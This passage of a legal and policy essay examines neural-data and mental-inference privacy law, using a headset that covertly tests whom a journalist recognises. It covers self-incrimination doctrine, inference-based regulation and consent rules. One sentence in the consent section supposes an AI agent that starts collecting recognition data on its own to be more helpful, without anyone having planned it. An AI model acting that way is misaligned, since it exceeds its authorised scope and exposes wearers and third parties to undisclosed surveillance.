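Whether police could force someone to take such a test is also unsettled. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, but it doesn't cover physical evidence. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court allowed police to take a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver without consent. In a remark that doesn't bind later courts, the opinion also suggested that lie detector tests might be different, because examiners use the body's responses to obtain what is essentially testimony.

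A P300 is like a blood sample in that the person can't choose whether to produce it. The better of two arguments for protecting it is that the examiner wants it only for what it reveals about the person's memory. The other is that the examiner causes the response. Alcohol is in the blood whether or not anybody asks a question, while a P300 to the word "earrings" occurs only because an examiner showed the word to someone with a particular memory. But police can also cause a response by making a driver's eyes follow a moving object, and courts generally treat the result as physical evidence.

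The Fifth Amendment would probably not help the journalist, because naming a source doesn't usually incriminate the journalist. Many states have shield laws that protect journalists' sources, but Congress hasn't passed one for federal cases. Legislators wrote the state laws for journalists who refuse to answer questions or hand over notes, so it is unclear how those laws would apply to a brain recording.

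If the headset company has already stored the note, the police might not need a test. They can demand the note from the company, and the protection against self-incrimination doesn't cover evidence that somebody else hands over. Montana's warrant rule would limit such demands for EEG data but not for pupil size.

India has a clearer rule. In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), two years after the Pune murder conviction, its Supreme Court held that forcing anyone to undergo a polygraph, a brain-wave test or questioning under drugs violates the constitutional rights to personal liberty and against self-incrimination. The court treated a bodily response that reveals knowledge as a form of testimony, even if the person says nothing. A person can still volunteer for a test, with safeguards such as confirming their consent before a magistrate. The result isn't admissible as evidence, but anything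 the police find with its help can be admitted.

### Regulating the inference instead of the signal

In August 2026 Horiuchi, an education researcher at Rikkyo University in Tokyo, published the most detailed argument for ignoring the source of an inference when deciding whether the law covers it. In the main example, an employer receives a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable. The score comes from a wearable brain sensor in one version and from the applicant's writing and old social media posts in the other. Both scores are equally accurate and have the same consequences, but a neural-data law covers only the first, so an employer could avoid the law by switching to text.

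Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, agrees that protecting neural data is necessary but far from enough, because other data can reveal so much about the mind. The World Economic Forum (2025) also wants regulators to protect people from inferences about their mental states, whatever data those inferences are based on.

Under Horiuchi's proposal, the law would apply when technology produces a score, label or other output about an identifiable person, and someone treats that output as evidence of how the person thinks, feels, attends, remembers or intends. The output doesn't have to be true. Recognizing a face involves memory, so "this person knows that face" would qualify whether it came from EEG, gaze or typing.

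Companies would have duties when they choose the sensors and what to show, when the software reaches a conclusion, and when someone uses that conclusion. The duties at the first stage are especially relevant to recognition, because a test depends on controlling what the person sees. A company that designed a feed to draw out responses to familiar faces would therefore have duties before it stored any notes.

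The proposal is weaker on what to ban. The presumption of a ban covers a covert inference only if it concerns a core attribute, such as mental health or political commitment, and someone uses it for manipulation or a major decision. Knowing a confidential source isn't clearly a core attribute. A covert test of the journalist might instead fall into the middle of three levels of duty, because a headset monitors its wearer continuously. That level requires explicit permission and limits on how long a company keeps data. If an employer used the result in deciding whom to dismiss, the strictest level would apply, with independent review. Horiuchi acknowledges that the levels are provisional and untested in practice.

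The strongest argument for singling out neural data is that a recording may contain much more than anyone can decode today. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, in *Mental privacy*, write that consumer devices measuring signals at the scalp can already support inferences about inner language, emotion and sexual orientation, among other things. Colorado's legislators worried about future decoding as well as present uses. If a company keeps ten years of raw EEG, it could apply methods that didn't exist when it made the recordings. Future methods could probably extract less new information from a log of button presses.

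A rule about neural data is also easier to apply, because companies know whether they sell a brain sensor. It is easier to pass, too. The Neurorights Foundation's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026) reports that the first four states all considered and rejected protecting data inferred from other body sensors. California's narrower bill passed 38–0 in the state senate and 76–0 in the assembly. The foundation argues that data from other sensors is much less sensitive and that more industries would fight its regulation. The American Medical Association also opposes broadening the definition.

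The claim that EEG is more sensitive than pupil data is hard to defend when both are used to infer that someone knows a face. Pupils also react involuntarily, and a record that someone recognized a face is no more harmful when it comes from EEG than when it comes from an eye camera. Raw EEG may reveal more as decoding improves, which justifies stricter rules for storing it but not leaving pupil data out of the law.

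The two approaches are compatible in principle. Horiuchi would add duties for implants and for devices closely integrated with the body, on top of the common rule. The disagreement is about whether a broader bill would lose the near-unanimous support the narrow ones had.

### Whether anyone can consent to this

Most of these laws rely on consent, though legislators in Colorado and Montana found that people who agree to a narrow use of their neural data are unlikely to know how much they are sharing. Both states' laws still let a company use the data once the person has agreed.

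Under Vermont's law, consent must be a clear act that is freely given, specific and informed, and accepting general terms of use isn't enough. By that standard, a journalist who agreed to eye tracking in order to select buttons hasn't agreed to a recognition test. Agreeing to "personalization" wouldn't be specific enough either, since hardly anyone would take that word to include finding out which people on the screen they have met.

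People can give meaningful consent to a test that is described to them beforehand, as laboratory volunteers do. The volunteers know that faces will appear, what the examiner wants to learn and when the test will end. In the headset case, wearers know none of this. An agent could also start collecting recognition data on its own to be more helpful, without anyone having planned it, and the company can't inform wearers about a purpose it doesn't know about.

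A warning during use would not solve the problem unless it came before the photograph, because a notice shown with it would tell the journalist about the test only after it had begun.

People must also be able to refuse in practice. UNESCO's recommendation addresses companies that require people to give up this kind of data to use a product. When a headset works only by eye control, a wearer's agreement to eye tracking is weak evidence of what they are willing to reveal.

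A limit on the purposes data can be used for works better here because the wearer doesn't have to foresee anything. Vermont's law allows a company to process sensitive data only as far as is reasonably necessary for the purposes of the collection, even if the person has consented. Secretly testing whom a wearer knows isn't necessary for selecting buttons. The weak point, according to Cooley, is that a company could list very broad purposes at the start and argue that everything it does later is necessary for them. The attorney general and the courts will have to decide whether that argument works. The limit covers all data that the law calls sensitive, including biometric data. Pupil size isn't neural data under the law, so the limit would apply to it only if it fell into another sensitive category.

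Even ideal consent from the wearer would not cover the other person in the photograph. If a headset records that a journalist recognizes a source's face, that record is the personal data of both people under the GDPR. The source may have the most to lose, but might never have worn a headset or heard of the company.
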